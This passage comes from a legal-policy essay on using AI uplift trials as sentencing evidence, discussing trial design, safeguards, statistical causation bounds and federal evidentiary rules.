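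Nobody carried out those plans, so the scores are experts' predictions of what would have happened. The experts also rated the quality of the model's instruction, and in the chemical part of the study they judged 69 percent of it to be at expert level or better. Yet the model's help did not meet Amazon's threshold for material uplift. The 69 percent figure would sound damning in court, but it doesn't measure how much better people did with the model than with a search engine.

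Some interviewees proposed shared libraries of test tasks, so that each team would not have to invent its own. One suggested asking experts and decision-makers before an uplift trial how well the task represents the real activity, and recording what they think each possible result would mean. Otherwise people may decide a task was unrealistic only after they see a result they dislike.

Hacking tests that measure only attacks also leave out the help AI may be giving defenders, as Sperisen and colleagues point out. The researchers want future tests to include people who actively defend the system. Until tests do so, they may overstate how much AI adds to the danger of an attack on a well-defended company.

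### Safeguards and skill at prompting

A trial that switches off a model's safeguards will probably overstate the help that a defendant got from the public version. But testing a model only with its safeguards on can make it look safer than it will be once someone finds a way around them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) mentions this risk and proposes a standard for how developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under the standard, a report must name the exact model version, the active safeguards, and anything the testers did to get around them.

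A trial is more useful to a court when it matches what the defendant did. A test of a model without safeguards is a reasonable comparison for someone who had disabled them, but not for someone who gave up after a refusal. Amazon changed its model after the test, so a prosecutor could not fairly use the original radiological result against someone who used the public version.

Trial results also depend on how well participants use the AI. On a molecular biology test run by Zhang and colleagues, the best model scored 49.2 percent by itself, while novices using AI scored 25.3 percent. A defendant who was better at questioning chatbots could have gotten more help than those novices did. In the Los Alamos biology study, by contrast, the experts' help sometimes included writing another prompt, which a person at home would have to do alone.

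Training participants to use AI better may make a trial less useful to a court. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that people often confuse how well the public uses AI today with how well it might after a few more years of practice. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know about that future skill, but a judge needs to know what the defendant could do on the date of the crime, and heavily trained participants might be a poor guide to that. A large enough trial would serve both purposes if it reported results separately for experienced and inexperienced AI users.

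### Models that change

New models made the RAND hacking trial's results outdated within a month of publication. Aguirre and colleagues published the trial on May 28, 2026, and Sperisen and colleagues reported much better results from AI agents on June 25. A judge who relied on the May results in a case about an agent's attack that summer would have badly underestimated how much AI helped.

For a crime committed with a chatbot in October 2025, however, the older trial is better evidence, and the agents' results would exaggerate what the defendant had available. Courts often sentence people long after the crime, so they need results that developers now have little reason to look at. They may also need the old model itself if an opposing expert wants to repeat the test.

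Models can also change during a trial. Active Site's AI group received GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Everyone in the group got each model at the same time, so the comparison with the control group remained fair, but the result reflects a mixture of models. Hidden changes are worse; one interviewee said that while the team was planning a hacking study, a model began refusing more requests although its name had not changed, and the team could not get the earlier version back. Researchers want developers to keep a fixed version available throughout a study and to label every version clearly.

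Romero-Severson and colleagues propose running a few large trials to find the steps where AI helps people most, then turning those steps into automated tests that researchers can repeat on every new model. This would be much cheaper than running a new trial each time. A court would still need evidence that a model's score on such a test predicts how well people do with its help, and chatbots' test scores have often differed from the results people get when using them.

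### Results that stay private

For commercial or security reasons, researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed. Even published results can be hard to interpret. One interviewee complained that developers' safety reports often leave unclear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or wrote a plan.

It is hard to say whom this secrecy favors. A developer may not want to advertise that its model helps attackers, and officials may withhold the most alarming findings, so the public record could understate uplift. But researchers in many fields are less likely to publish a trial that found no effect, which would make the record overstate uplift.

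McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave dangerous details out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. This could reassure the public, but a defendant's expert still couldn't check the details. They wrote their reporting standard for tests of models alone and offer only preliminary guidance on trials with people. The standard covers how clearly a developer reports a study, so a badly designed trial could satisfy every item.

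*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* ranks studies by how far outsiders can check them. At the lowest level, the researchers say which open-science practices they followed. At the second, they share their data and materials, at the third, an independent party verifies what they shared, and at the highest, other researchers repeat the analysis or the whole study. Sharing data matters because a judge deciding whether AI doubled the danger needs an accurate estimate, and analysts can reach different estimates from the same data. In a large project on the social and behavioral sciences, 74 percent of reanalyses reached the original general conclusion, but only 34 percent closely matched the original estimate.

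Courts should also ask who funded a trial. One of Active Site's funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers. The Forum also had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication. Hong and colleagues say that the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers registered their plan in advance and published the analysis code, so a court could check how they calculated the results.

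### Should these trials test hypotheses at all?

Romero-Severson and colleagues, who want uplift researchers to stop using significance testing, offer a rule of thumb for the size of a study. The number of people in the AI group should be about one divided by the chance that an offender would give up after a failure. If that chance is 1 percent, the group should have at least 100 people.

A researcher who wants to observe a success that happens about 1 percent of the time could test 100 people, which gives about a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one. That could reveal how a novice managed to do something dangerous, which is useful for designing safeguards, but one success would not show that AI had caused it.

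*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* takes nearly the opposite position, calling for a main outcome fixed in advance and a strict threshold for new causal claims. But it also treats statistical evidence as a matter of degree and recommends chat logs and interviews for learning why an effect occurred. The two sides disagree more about whether the average effect is worth trying to measure than about what data to collect.

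The usual significance test checks whether AI had any effect, but a court may need to know whether the effect was large enough to meet a legal threshold. Suppose the law required AI to have at least doubled the chance of success. One trial finds a risk ratio between 1.1 and 1.6, and another finds one between 0.9 and 5. Only the first result is statistically significant, but it is good evidence for the defendant because the whole range is well below 2. The second leaves open whether AI doubled the chance of success. Researchers who write for courts should therefore report the size of the effect and compare it with the legal threshold as well as with no effect.

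### Why "could not rule out" does not prove a fact

Under the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, developers state which test results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. Many results fall in between, and a cautious developer then acts as if the model had the capability. The developer also plans for the worst plausible user, someone patient, well equipped and good at getting around refusals, because there may be such a person among millions of users.

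A judge sentencing one defendant cannot assume that this defendant was patient, well equipped or good at getting around refusals. The prosecution has to prove it, usually by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not. Three invented trials show how much this standard differs from the developer's.

| Estimated risk ratio (95% interval) | Can a developer rule out a doubling? | Chance that AI at least doubled success |
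|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (1.1 to 1.8) | Yes | Under 1% |
| 1.5 (0.9 to 2.5) | No | About 13% |
| 2.5 (1.6 to 3.9) | No | About 84% |

The last column applies when the trial is the only evidence. A judge could not find from the second trial that AI had doubled anyone's chance of success, because it probably had not. The third trial would support that finding about its participants, but not yet about the defendant.

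The developer could truthfully write "we could not rule out a doubling" after either the second or the third trial. A judge who reads only that sentence cannot tell whether the chance of a doubling is 13 percent or 84 percent. Treating the sentence as proof would also shift the burden of proof to the defendant, who would have to show that AI had not made the crime more dangerous.

Some weaknesses matter less to a court than to a developer. Hong and colleagues caution that their trial may not give a suitable estimate of worst-case risk, partly because their participants were inexperienced with AI and newer tools are better. A developer should respond by running harder tests. But a judge sentencing an inexperienced person who used a mid-2025 chatbot doesn't need a worst-case estimate, and might find the trial more relevant because it tested similar people and tools.

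### What a trial report would need

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a template for stating a result in one sentence. The sentence covers the people studied, their task, their AI access, the comparison, the length of the study, the size of the effect with its interval, and the limits on where the result applies. A claim that does not fit the template usually goes further than the evidence. An expert who cannot complete such a sentence should not tell a judge how much AI helps offenders.

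Before relying on a trial, a court would need a report that gives:

- the participants' skills and experience with AI, how the researchers recruited them, and how they differ from the defendant;
- the exact model versions, the dates of use, any changes during the trial, and which safeguards were on;
- what the control group could use, including whether its search engine showed AI answers;
- how many people in the control group used AI anyway, and the results with everyone counted in their assigned group;
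- the parts of the real crime that the task left out, and whether people used AI from the start or only to revise earlier work;
- the time, money, equipment, training and expert help that participants had;
- the main outcome and the analysis plan, registered before anyone saw the results, with every later change explained;
- the number of successes and participants in each group, the risk ratio, the difference in percentage points, and the uncertainty of both;
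- how likely it is that the effect reaches the threshold the law sets, if the law sets one;
- who scored the work, and whether they knew which participants had used AI;
- who paid for the trial, and who could have stopped its publication;
- enough data, chat logs and code for an opposing expert to repeat the analysis, under a protective order if the details are dangerous.

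## From a group average to one defendant

Even a flawless uplift trial measures AI's effect on a group, which is of limited help to a judge sentencing one person. Suppose a trial finds that AI doubles the rate at which novices break into a practice network. A novice who uses AI to break into a real network may have been unable to do it otherwise, or could have managed with web search. The trial can help a judge estimate how common each kind of novice is, but it can't identify which kind the defendant is.

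### Experts on groups and experts on individuals

Courts face this problem whenever a scientist testifies. In *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony* (2014), the legal scholars Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin separate framework evidence, which describes a general finding, from diagnostic evidence, which applies the finding to the case. An expert gives framework evidence by explaining why eyewitnesses make mistakes, and diagnostic evidence by testifying that a particular eyewitness was mistaken. Nearly all eyewitness researchers say their science does not allow them to give diagnostic evidence.

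Judges have been inconsistent about which kind they want. A federal court in Alabama let an expert on eyewitness testimony explain the research but not discuss the witnesses in the case. An appeals court in North Carolina upheld the exclusion of another expert, partly because he had not interviewed the witnesses.

A researcher who ran an uplift trial could give framework evidence. To give diagnostic evidence, the researcher would need a tested method for judging from a person's history and chat logs whether that person would have failed without AI, and none of the uplift trials tested one. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), a sex-discrimination case, the sociologist William Bielby described general research on stereotypes and then concluded that Wal-Mart's policies contributed to pay gaps. The Supreme Court gave his opinion little weight because he could not say how regularly stereotypes affected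 the company's decisions. An uplift expert who called the defendant "the kind of novice AI helps" would face the same criticism.

Faigman and colleagues also describe two ways evidence can fail to fit a case. Evidence lacks legal fit if it concerns a fact that is irrelevant under the law. Under a use test, for example, an uplift trial lacks legal fit because only the defendant's use of AI matters. Evidence lacks empirical fit if the research doesn't apply to the disputed fact. A trial about growing cells would lack empirical fit in a fraud case, even under an effect test.

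### The doubling-of-risk rule

People who sue over a toxic exposure must usually prove that the substance can cause their illness (general causation) and that it did so in them (specific causation). Epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, addresses only general causation, according to *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a manual for federal judges.

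Some courts use a numerical threshold to decide whether evidence about a group can prove what caused one person's injury. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (43 F.3d 1311, 1995), the Ninth Circuit considered claims that the morning-sickness drug Bendectin had caused limb defects. About one baby in 1,000 has such a defect without the drug. The court required evidence that the rate among exposed babies was more than two in 1,000. At exactly two, half of the affected babies would have had the defect anyway, so the rate must be higher for the drug to be more likely than not the cause of any one case. The families lost because none of their experts claimed that Bendectin more than doubled the risk.

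Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a legal blog post, lists other courts that have applied or discussed the rule. Regulators do not have to meet it. Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014) quotes Judge Jack Weinstein, who wrote that an agency may restrict a toxic substance even if it very probably causes no harm, while a court needs a probability above 50 percent.

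The doubling-of-risk rule concerns whether AI probably made the difference in one person's case. Its threshold of 2 is unrelated to the one from the earlier comparison with the fraud loss table, which concerned how much danger AI should add to justify two more offense levels.

### Where the formula comes from

The probability of causation is the chance that a person who succeeded with AI would have failed without it. In the first invented trial, 30 of 100 people succeeded with AI and 20 of 100 without it. If the two groups were alike, about 20 of the 30 successful AI users would have succeeded anyway. The other 10 would have failed without AI, so the probability of causation is 10 out of 30, or 33 percent.

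With *p₁* as the success rate with AI and *p₀* as the rate without it, the calculation is:

probability of causation = (*p₁* − *p₀*) ÷ *p₁* = 1 − *p₀* ÷ *p₁* = 1 − 1/RR

When the risk ratio (RR) is 2, the formula gives 50 percent, which is where the courts' rule comes from.

The formula gives the right answer for a defendant only if four conditions hold. The people with and without AI must be otherwise alike, which random assignment tends to ensure within a trial. The defendant must resemble the trial's participants and have faced a similar task with a similar model. The measured rates must be close to the true ones. Finally, AI must never cause someone to fail who would have succeeded without it. Statisticians call this monotonicity, and it is doubtful for chatbots. For example, an Active Site participant who would have found the right DNA fragments in a published protocol could instead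 have followed a chatbot's wrong advice and failed.

### When AI hurts some of its users

If AI can hurt as well as help people's chances of success, very different groups of people can produce the same trial result. The table shows two possible groups of 100 for the invented trial. In both, 30 people would succeed with AI and 20 would succeed without it.

| | AI hurts nobody | AI hurts as many as possible |
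|---|---|---|
| Succeed either way | 20 | 0 |
| Succeed only with AI | 10 | 30 |
| Succeed only without AI | 0 | 20 |
| Fail either way | 70 | 50 |
| Probability of causation | 33% | 100% |

*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) calls the people in the second row "responders". Researchers cannot count them directly, because nobody can attempt the same task for the first time both with and without AI.

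Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how much a trial can establish without assuming monotonicity. They proved that the probability of causation lies between two limits:

(*p₁* − *p₀*) ÷ *p₁* ≤ probability of causation ≤ (1 − *p₀*) ÷ *p₁*

A lower limit below 0 counts as 0, and an upper limit above 1 counts as 1. The lower limit is the share of AI users' successes beyond what the group would have achieved without AI. The upper limit depends on how many people would have failed without AI, because only their successes can be due to it. If few people fail without AI, it cannot have caused many of the successes. No analysis of the trial's two success rates alone could narrow these limits.

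The familiar 1 − 1/RR is therefore a minimum. For this reason, Tian and Pearl call the courts' doubling rule "conservative". If the groups are comparable, a ratio above 2 guarantees a probability above one half. Their result also undercuts the Ninth Circuit's remark that a ratio below 2 "actually tends to disprove legal causation". In the invented trial, the ratio is 1.5 and the probability could be anywhere from 33 to 100 percent. This does not help a prosecutor much, because the prosecutor has to prove the fact and the trial guarantees only that the probability is at least 33 percent.

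### What the biology trials imply

The formula and the limits give these results for the Active Site laboratory trial and the computer-based biology trial. The last column does not account for sampling error.

| Result | Without AI | With AI | Risk ratio | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site, combined estimate for a typical task | – | – | 1.42 | At least 30% |
| Active Site, top of the range for that estimate | – | – | 2.62 | At least 62% |
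| Active Site, all three central tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0–100% |
| Active Site, growing cells, regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 | 22–47% |
| Computer-based trial | About 5% | Over 17% | About 3.5 | 71–100% |

The 62 percent figure, which a prosecutor might quote, comes from the most favorable end of a wide range. If the uncertainty roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the true ratio has only about a 14 percent chance of being above 2. Averaging the formula over the whole range gives just under 30 percent.

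The counts for the three central tasks cannot establish whether AI caused any particular person to finish. The four people who finished with AI might all have finished without it, or they might all have needed it while AI misled others who would have finished without it.

The cell-growing result is more informative because so many people succeeded without AI. Of the 64 regular attenders without AI, 24 failed. If 24 of the 64 regular attenders with AI would also have failed without it, and all 24 succeeded because of AI, they would make up only 47 percent of the 51 who succeeded. A regular attender who grew cells with AI therefore probably would have done so anyway. But this conclusion may not hold when counting everyone who started the trial, because the share of successful AI users who needed AI could then be anywhere from 20 to 65 percent.

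In the computer-based trial, "success" means a correct answer, so 71 percent is the minimum chance that a novice who answered correctly with AI would have answered incorrectly without it. This minimum depends heavily on the problem set. Zhang and colleagues report average scores of 41.3 percent with AI and 10.4 percent without it on questions about human pathogens. Treating these scores as success rates gives a minimum of 75 percent. For a programming task about DNA fragments, where the scores were 77.8 and 16.7 percent, the minimum is 79 percent. For the virology design problem, where people without AI scored slightly higher, it is zero. An expert could honestly arrive at almost any figure depending on which task they chose, so a court should ask why they think that task resembles the crime.

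### Putting an odds ratio into the formula

The formula uses a risk ratio, and an expert who substitutes an odds ratio can reverse the outcome. Among the regular attenders, the odds of growing cells were 51 to 13 with AI and 40 to 24 without it, so the odds ratio is about 2.35. With that ratio, the formula gives 58 percent, which would pass the more-likely-than-not standard. The correct minimum is 22 percent, and the correct maximum is also below 50 percent.

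The mistake is smaller when success is rare, because odds and probabilities are then nearly the same. The odds ratio of 4.16 in the computer-based trial gives 76 percent instead of 71. But a judge can't tell how large the mistake is from the ratio alone, which is another reason to insist on knowing how many people succeeded in each group.

### Averages that describe nobody

An experiment's average result can be wrong for every kind of participant. If half the participants in the hypothetical password-stealing experiment were beginners and half were professionals, the average could be too high for one group and too low for the other.

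| | Without AI | With AI | Risk ratio | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 2% | 30% | 15 | 93–100% |
| Professionals | 60% | 66% | 1.1 | 9–61% |
| Everyone | 31% | 48% | 1.5 | 35–100% |

A judge who saw only the last row would find insufficient proof that AI made the difference for the novice defendant, although it almost certainly did. If beginners had made up a somewhat larger share of the trial, the overall ratio would have passed 2, and the judge might have wrongly found that the expert needed AI.

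Professionals are half of the participants but 69 percent of those who succeed with AI. So if the police know only that someone used AI and got in, that person is probably skilled, and AI is less likely to have been necessary. If independent evidence shows that the offender was a beginner, AI is more likely to have been necessary.

*Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'* (Cai, 2012) showed that dividing people by known traits can also narrow the limits for the whole group. In this example, out of every 200 participants, at most 30 successful beginners and 40 successful professionals would have failed without AI. That is 70 of the 96 successes, so the upper limit for the whole group falls from 100 percent to 73 percent. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) extends the idea to cases where researchers know only part of how the causes are connected.

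In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit allowed for narrower comparisons. Its example was a birth defect linked to both smoking and drinking, with a ratio of 1.5 for all smokers. A smoker who did not drink might show that her ratio was above 2 by comparing nondrinkers who smoked with nondrinkers who did not smoke. A prosecutor could similarly compare novices who used AI with novices who did not.

Each further split into subgroups leaves fewer people to compare, however, and the real trials don't have many participants to split. Active Site recruited only novices, so its trial cannot show how much experts gain. The usual assumption that beginners gain most might be wrong for laboratory work. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained people can spot a chatbot's errors and ask better questions, which could make AI more useful to them than to novices.

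### People who choose to use AI

Random assignment makes a trial's groups comparable, but real offenders choose whether to use AI. Tian and Pearl show how much that choice can matter with an invented lawsuit, in which Mr. A dies after taking a drug and his family sues the manufacturer. In the example's randomized experiment, 16 of 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 of 1,000 without it. The formula gives a probability of causation of only 12.5 percent.

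The family also had records of patients who had made their own choice. Of 1,000 who took the drug, 2 died, and of 1,000 who avoided it, 28 died. According to the experiment, 14 in 1,000 patients would die without the drug, which is 28 of these 2,000. The patients who avoided the drug account for all 28. Nobody who chose to take it would have died without it, so the drug killed the 2 who took it and died, and the probability of causation for Mr. A is 100 percent. The patients who would die without the drug had for some reason avoided it, and the experiment could not reveal this because its patients had no choice.

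Something similar could happen with AI. If skilled hackers prefer to write their own programs, most of those who use a chatbot may need it, and a trial would understate the probability of causation for them. The trial would overstate that probability if skilled hackers are the keenest users of AI. To find out which is true, researchers would need to know how often offenders succeed when they choose AI and when they choose not to use it. Police records can't provide those rates, because they leave out most failures and all offenders who were never detected.

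### Failed attempts and crimes that happened sooner

The probability of causation applies only to someone who succeeded. If a man uses AI to attack a hospital's network and fails, there is no success for AI to have caused. A court can still ask how much risk his use of AI added, by comparing the chance of success for people like him with and without it. The doubling rule does not apply to that question, because a rise from 20 to 30 percent is added risk even though the chance has not doubled. The defense could also argue that the chatbot misled him and made the attack less dangerous than it would have been without it.

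A court could also ask about risk after a successful crime, and the answer may seem to conflict with the answer about causation. A ratio of 1.42 means that AI made success 42 percent more likely on average. If AI never makes someone fail who would have succeeded without it, the same ratio means there is about a 70 percent chance that a particular person who succeeded with AI would have done so anyway. Monaco's phrase, "made significantly more dangerous", fits the question about risk better, while the Italian condition that AI made the consequences worse fits the question about causation.

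Even the amount of risk AI adds depends partly on the individual. If success is mostly luck, AI may raise everyone's chances by a similar amount, and the average describes each person reasonably well. If success depends mostly on ability, AI may greatly improve a few people's chances and do nothing for the rest. A trial in which each person makes one attempt cannot distinguish these possibilities, but having each person repeatedly attempt similar tasks could help.

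The formula also misses help that only makes a crime happen sooner. The chatbot saved the expert in the password example three days, but his theft would have happened either way, so the probability of causation is zero. Similarly, a comparison of who had succeeded by the end of the trial at Active Site omits the time that AI saved people growing cells.

Injury lawyers disagree about the same problem. According to Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015), the judges' manual on scientific evidence says the doubling rule fails when, for example, a disease merely starts earlier. The blog responds that epidemiologists can calculate separate ratios for particular periods after exposure. Uplift researchers could likewise report the ratio after each week, which would help a court if timing mattered, for instance because the victim fixed the security flaw on the second day.

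### What the defendant would have used instead

Every probability of causation depends on what would have replaced the AI. Zhang and colleagues gave participants several models and compared them with people who had none, so the 71 percent figure applies to having any AI. Suppose people with only a rival chatbot would have scored 16 percent instead of 17. The chance that a correct answer depended on the better chatbot would then be at least 1 in 17, or about 6 percent.

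If a sentencing rule is about AI in general, a defendant should not escape it by showing that another chatbot would have worked as well, because he would still have used AI to commit the crime. The other chatbot matters if the prosecutor argues that the defendant's choice of model made the crime worse, for example because he paid for one without safeguards. If he could have gotten the same code from a free public chatbot, the missing safeguards made no difference to the result, though choosing a model without them may still be evidence of what he intended.

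Without AI, the defendant might also have turned to a hired hacker or a skilled friend instead of web search. Or he might have given up and committed no crime, even if he could easily have completed the task without AI. Uplift trials do not measure that possibility, because researchers tell participants what to attempt.

### Burrage and but-for cause

The Supreme Court's leading case on causation in federal sentencing law is *Burrage v. United States* (2014). Joshua Banka, a longtime drug user, died after a binge that included heroin he had bought from Marcus Burrage. A heroin dealer faces at least 20 years in prison if death "results from" the use of the drug. The medical experts could not say whether Banka would have lived without the heroin, although one thought his death would have been much less likely.

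The Court held that this was not enough. At least when the drug alone would not have killed the victim, it must be a but-for cause, meaning that the victim would have lived without it. The government had argued that a contributing cause should be enough. Justice Antonin Scalia asked whether that meant making death 50 percent more likely, or 15 percent, or 5, and he thought such uncertainty had no place in criminal law. A judge applying "significantly more dangerous" would also have to decide how large an increase was enough.

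A but-for cause doesn't have to be the main cause. The Court gave the example of poison that kills a man already weakened by disease, who would have lived without the poison. Likewise, a chatbot that corrected the last error in a program could be a but-for cause of the attack even if the defendant wrote the rest. But if the defendant could and would have done the chatbot's work himself, the chatbot would not be a but-for cause, even if it did most of the work.

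*Burrage* interpreted the phrase "results from", but the Commission could use different wording in an AI enhancement. The special-skill enhancement, for example, applies when a skill "significantly facilitated" a crime, even if the crime could have been committed without it. If an AI enhancement required that the harm result from the use of AI, the prosecutor would need evidence about the probability of causation. If it required only that AI increased the risk, the difference between the success rates with and without AI would be more relevant.

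The ratio needed to prove but-for cause also rises quickly with the standard of proof. In *Burrage*, causation was a fact that a jury had to find beyond a reasonable doubt. Courts do not attach a number to that standard, but if it meant a 95 percent probability, a prosecutor with no other evidence would need a risk ratio of at least 20.

### Punishing people on statistics alone

Suppose a perfect experiment found that novices exactly like the defendant succeeded 2.5 times as often with AI as without it, and that AI caused none of them to fail. The probability of causation would be 60 percent. Many people would still object to adding months to his prison sentence based on how other novices performed.

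The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen posed a famous version of the problem in 1977. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. The organizers sue one spectator, using only those numbers as evidence. He probably did not pay, yet it seems wrong for him to lose the case. Courts sometimes express the same discomfort. Faigman and colleagues cite a 1982 Minnesota ruling that excluded testimony about how rape victims typically behave, because the jury "must decide what happened in this case".

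Even if all evidence rests on generalizations, an uplift trial that finds a fairly high percentage is still weaker evidence about one defendant than a DNA match. DNA analysts testify about how rarely a match would occur by chance in the population, and courts convict people partly on that basis. If someone else had left the DNA at the crime, it probably would not have matched the defendant, whereas the uplift trial would have had the same result whether or not he needed AI.

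A second reply is that refusing to use statistics also produces errors. Of 100 such novices, 60 owe their success to AI. Enhancing every sentence would wrongly punish 40 of them, and enhancing none would miss the other 60. The Ninth Circuit accepted that unfairness was "inevitable" when courts must rely on probabilities. In a lawsuit over money, wrongly deciding against either side is about equally bad, so it makes sense to minimize the number of errors. Criminal law usually treats undeserved prison time as worse than undeserved leniency, which is a reason to require more than 60 percent.

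A judge granting a variance could instead scale the increase to the probability, adding 60 percent of the months they would add for a proven effect. The total punishment would then be about right, but each of the 100 would get a sentence that was too long or too short.

Defenders of statistics can also point out that the Guidelines already rely on general claims about danger, as in the two-level increase for a gun in a drug case. This is a good argument for letting the Commission use uplift studies when it writes a rule, because the rule would apply to something the defendant did, such as using AI to write malicious code, and he could know about the rule in advance. The same argument is weaker support for letting a judge use a group average to find causation in an individual case, because nothing about the defendant's own conduct would support that finding.

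The objection is much weaker if the statistics are only a starting point. Suppose the trial evidence puts the probability of causation at 30 percent, and the chat log contains basic questions that are four times as likely from someone who needed AI as from someone who did not. The odds rise from 30-to-70 to 120-to-70, which is a probability of 63 percent. Now suppose the starting probability is 71 percent, and the log shows the defendant correcting the chatbot's mistakes. If such a log is four times as likely from someone who did not need AI, the probability falls to 38 percent. The factor of four is invented, and no one has measured how well chat logs separate the two groups. Researchers could estimate it by giving people one task without AI and a similar task with it, then comparing the chat logs of those who failed the first task with the logs of those who succeeded.

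## What must be proved at sentencing, and who can get the evidence

How strict the rules are for an uplift study depends on what the prosecutor wants to use it for. A judge decides the facts at a sentencing hearing if AI use affects only the advisory range or a variance, but a jury must decide them at trial if AI use changes the minimum or maximum sentence that Congress has set.

### Facts that a judge can find

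Federal Rule of Evidence 1101(d) exempts sentencing from almost all the rules that govern evidence at trial. The Fourth Circuit noted in *United States v. Hakim Rashid* that only the Guidelines and due process limit what a sentencing judge may consider. Section 6A1.3 of the Guidelines, reproduced in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Annotated 2025 Chapter 6* (2025), lets a judge use any relevant information that has "sufficient indicia of reliability to support its probable accuracy". This includes reliable hearsay (statements made outside the courtroom), so a prosecutor could submit an uplift study without calling any of the researchers to testify.

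The usual standard of proof at sentencing is a preponderance of the evidence, which the U.S. Sentencing Commission endorsed in *Amendment 387* (1991). The Ninth Circuit used to require stronger proof for findings that greatly lengthened a sentence, but dropped that requirement in 2024.

Evidence sometimes fails even this loose test. In *United States v. Miele*, the Third Circuit set aside a sentence based on the quantity of drugs sold because most of the critical evidence came from a drug-addicted informant with an impaired memory, and the trial judge had not explained how he resolved the inconsistencies. A published randomized trial would look far more reliable than that informant. The larger risk is that someone will summarize a good trial badly. The commentary to section 6A1.3 allows judges to rely on affidavits in many circumstances, and an investigator's affidavit might quote the "4.16×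 more accurate" figure from the computer-based biology trial without saying that it is an odds ratio.

The defendant has little time to respond to the presentence report, which proposes the facts and the guideline calculation. A probation officer must deliver it at least 35 days before sentencing, and each side then has 14 days to object. The judge may accept anything in the report that nobody disputes, but the prosecutor has to support any facts the defendant objects to. In the Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Workman* (2024), the trial judge told the prosecutor, "I need some evidence to support the statements in the report." Judges can extend these deadlines, but the laboratory work in the Active Site trial alone took eight weeks, so in practice a defendant can criticize existing studies but not commission a new one.

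According to the commentary, lengthy sentencing hearings should seldom be necessary, but an evidentiary hearing may sometimes be the only reliable way to settle a dispute. A defendant could cite that passage to request a hearing like the one on MDMA in McCarthy, with experts on both sides.

In many cases, the two sides will agree on the facts in a plea deal instead of proving them at sentencing. A defendant might agree that AI made the crime more dangerous in exchange for having another charge dismissed. That agreement would be poor evidence of uplift, since people often misjudge how much a chatbot helped them. The U.S. Sentencing Commission tells the parties not to include misleading facts in such agreements, and the judge can reject the facts they agree on.

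### Facts that a jury must find

In *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a jury, not a judge alone, must find beyond a reasonable doubt any fact that raises a sentence above the statutory maximum. The exception is an earlier conviction, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS requires jury to find whether prior offenses occurred on different occasions* (2024) explains. In *Alleyne v. United States* (2013), the Court extended the rule to facts that raise a mandatory minimum. It applied both rulings in *Erlinger v. United States* (2024), where a finding had raised both the minimum and the maximum. No jury is needed if the defendant admits the fact when pleading guilty.

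An AI enhancement in the Guidelines would change neither the statutory minimum nor the statutory maximum, so a judge could apply it without a jury. The maximum is often high enough that a judge could add years because of AI without exceeding it. Wire fraud carries up to 20 years, and trying to make a biological weapon carries up to life.

The fraud bill from Representatives Lieu and Dunn would be different because it raises the maximum fines. The Supreme Court applied *Apprendi* to criminal fines in *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012), so a prosecutor seeking the higher fine would probably have to prove to a jury that the defendant used AI. But the bill contains a use test, so the judge could exclude an uplift study as irrelevant. Jurors would need such a study only if Congress wrote an effect test into a statute.

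Even then, a prosecutor who fails to prove AI's effect to the jury could get a longer sentence for it, because the standard of proof at sentencing is lower. Suppose jurors convict a man of hacking but acquit him of a more serious version that requires proof that AI made the attack more dangerous. Since November 2024, judges have generally had to leave acquitted conduct out of the guideline calculation, except where it also helps to establish the crime of conviction. Using a chatbot to break in might qualify for that exception. The judge could also consider the AI use as a reason for a variance.

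### One study under both sets of rules

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony at trial and sets four requirements. The testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply those methods reliably to the case. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) repeats these requirements in a draft of another rule. Since 2023, the text of Rule 702 has stated that the side offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets all four. Before then, many judges had been admitting doubtful testimony and letting jurors decide its weight.

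The Supreme Court listed several signs that a method is reliable in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), an earlier ruling in the Bendectin lawsuit that later produced the doubling-of-risk rule. Judges consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, whether standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it, but no single factor is decisive.

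The hypothetical defendant had no laboratory training and tried to make a virus with a chatbot's help in August 2025. The prosecutor offers the Active Site trial as evidence that AI made his attempt significantly more dangerous. In one version of the case, the Guidelines contain an enhancement for this added danger, and in the other, Congress has set a ten-year minimum sentence for it.

| Factor | At a jury trial, for the ten-year minimum | At sentencing, for the enhancement |
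|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the dispute | Strong, because participants were also novices using mid-2025 chatbots | Equally strong |
| Enough data | Doubtful for the main outcome, since only nine people finished; better for growing cells | The judge can consider every result and discount the weak ones |
| Tested method | Random assignment, a plan registered in advance, and staff who did not know whose samples they were testing | The same features make the results probably accurate |
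| Error rate | Known but large: the combined estimate of 1.42 has a range of 0.74 to 2.62 | The range affects what the study proves |
| Review by others | The researchers published their code, so an opposing expert can check the analysis | The judge may accept a summary |
| Standards | Guidelines for such trials exist, but they are new | Not required |
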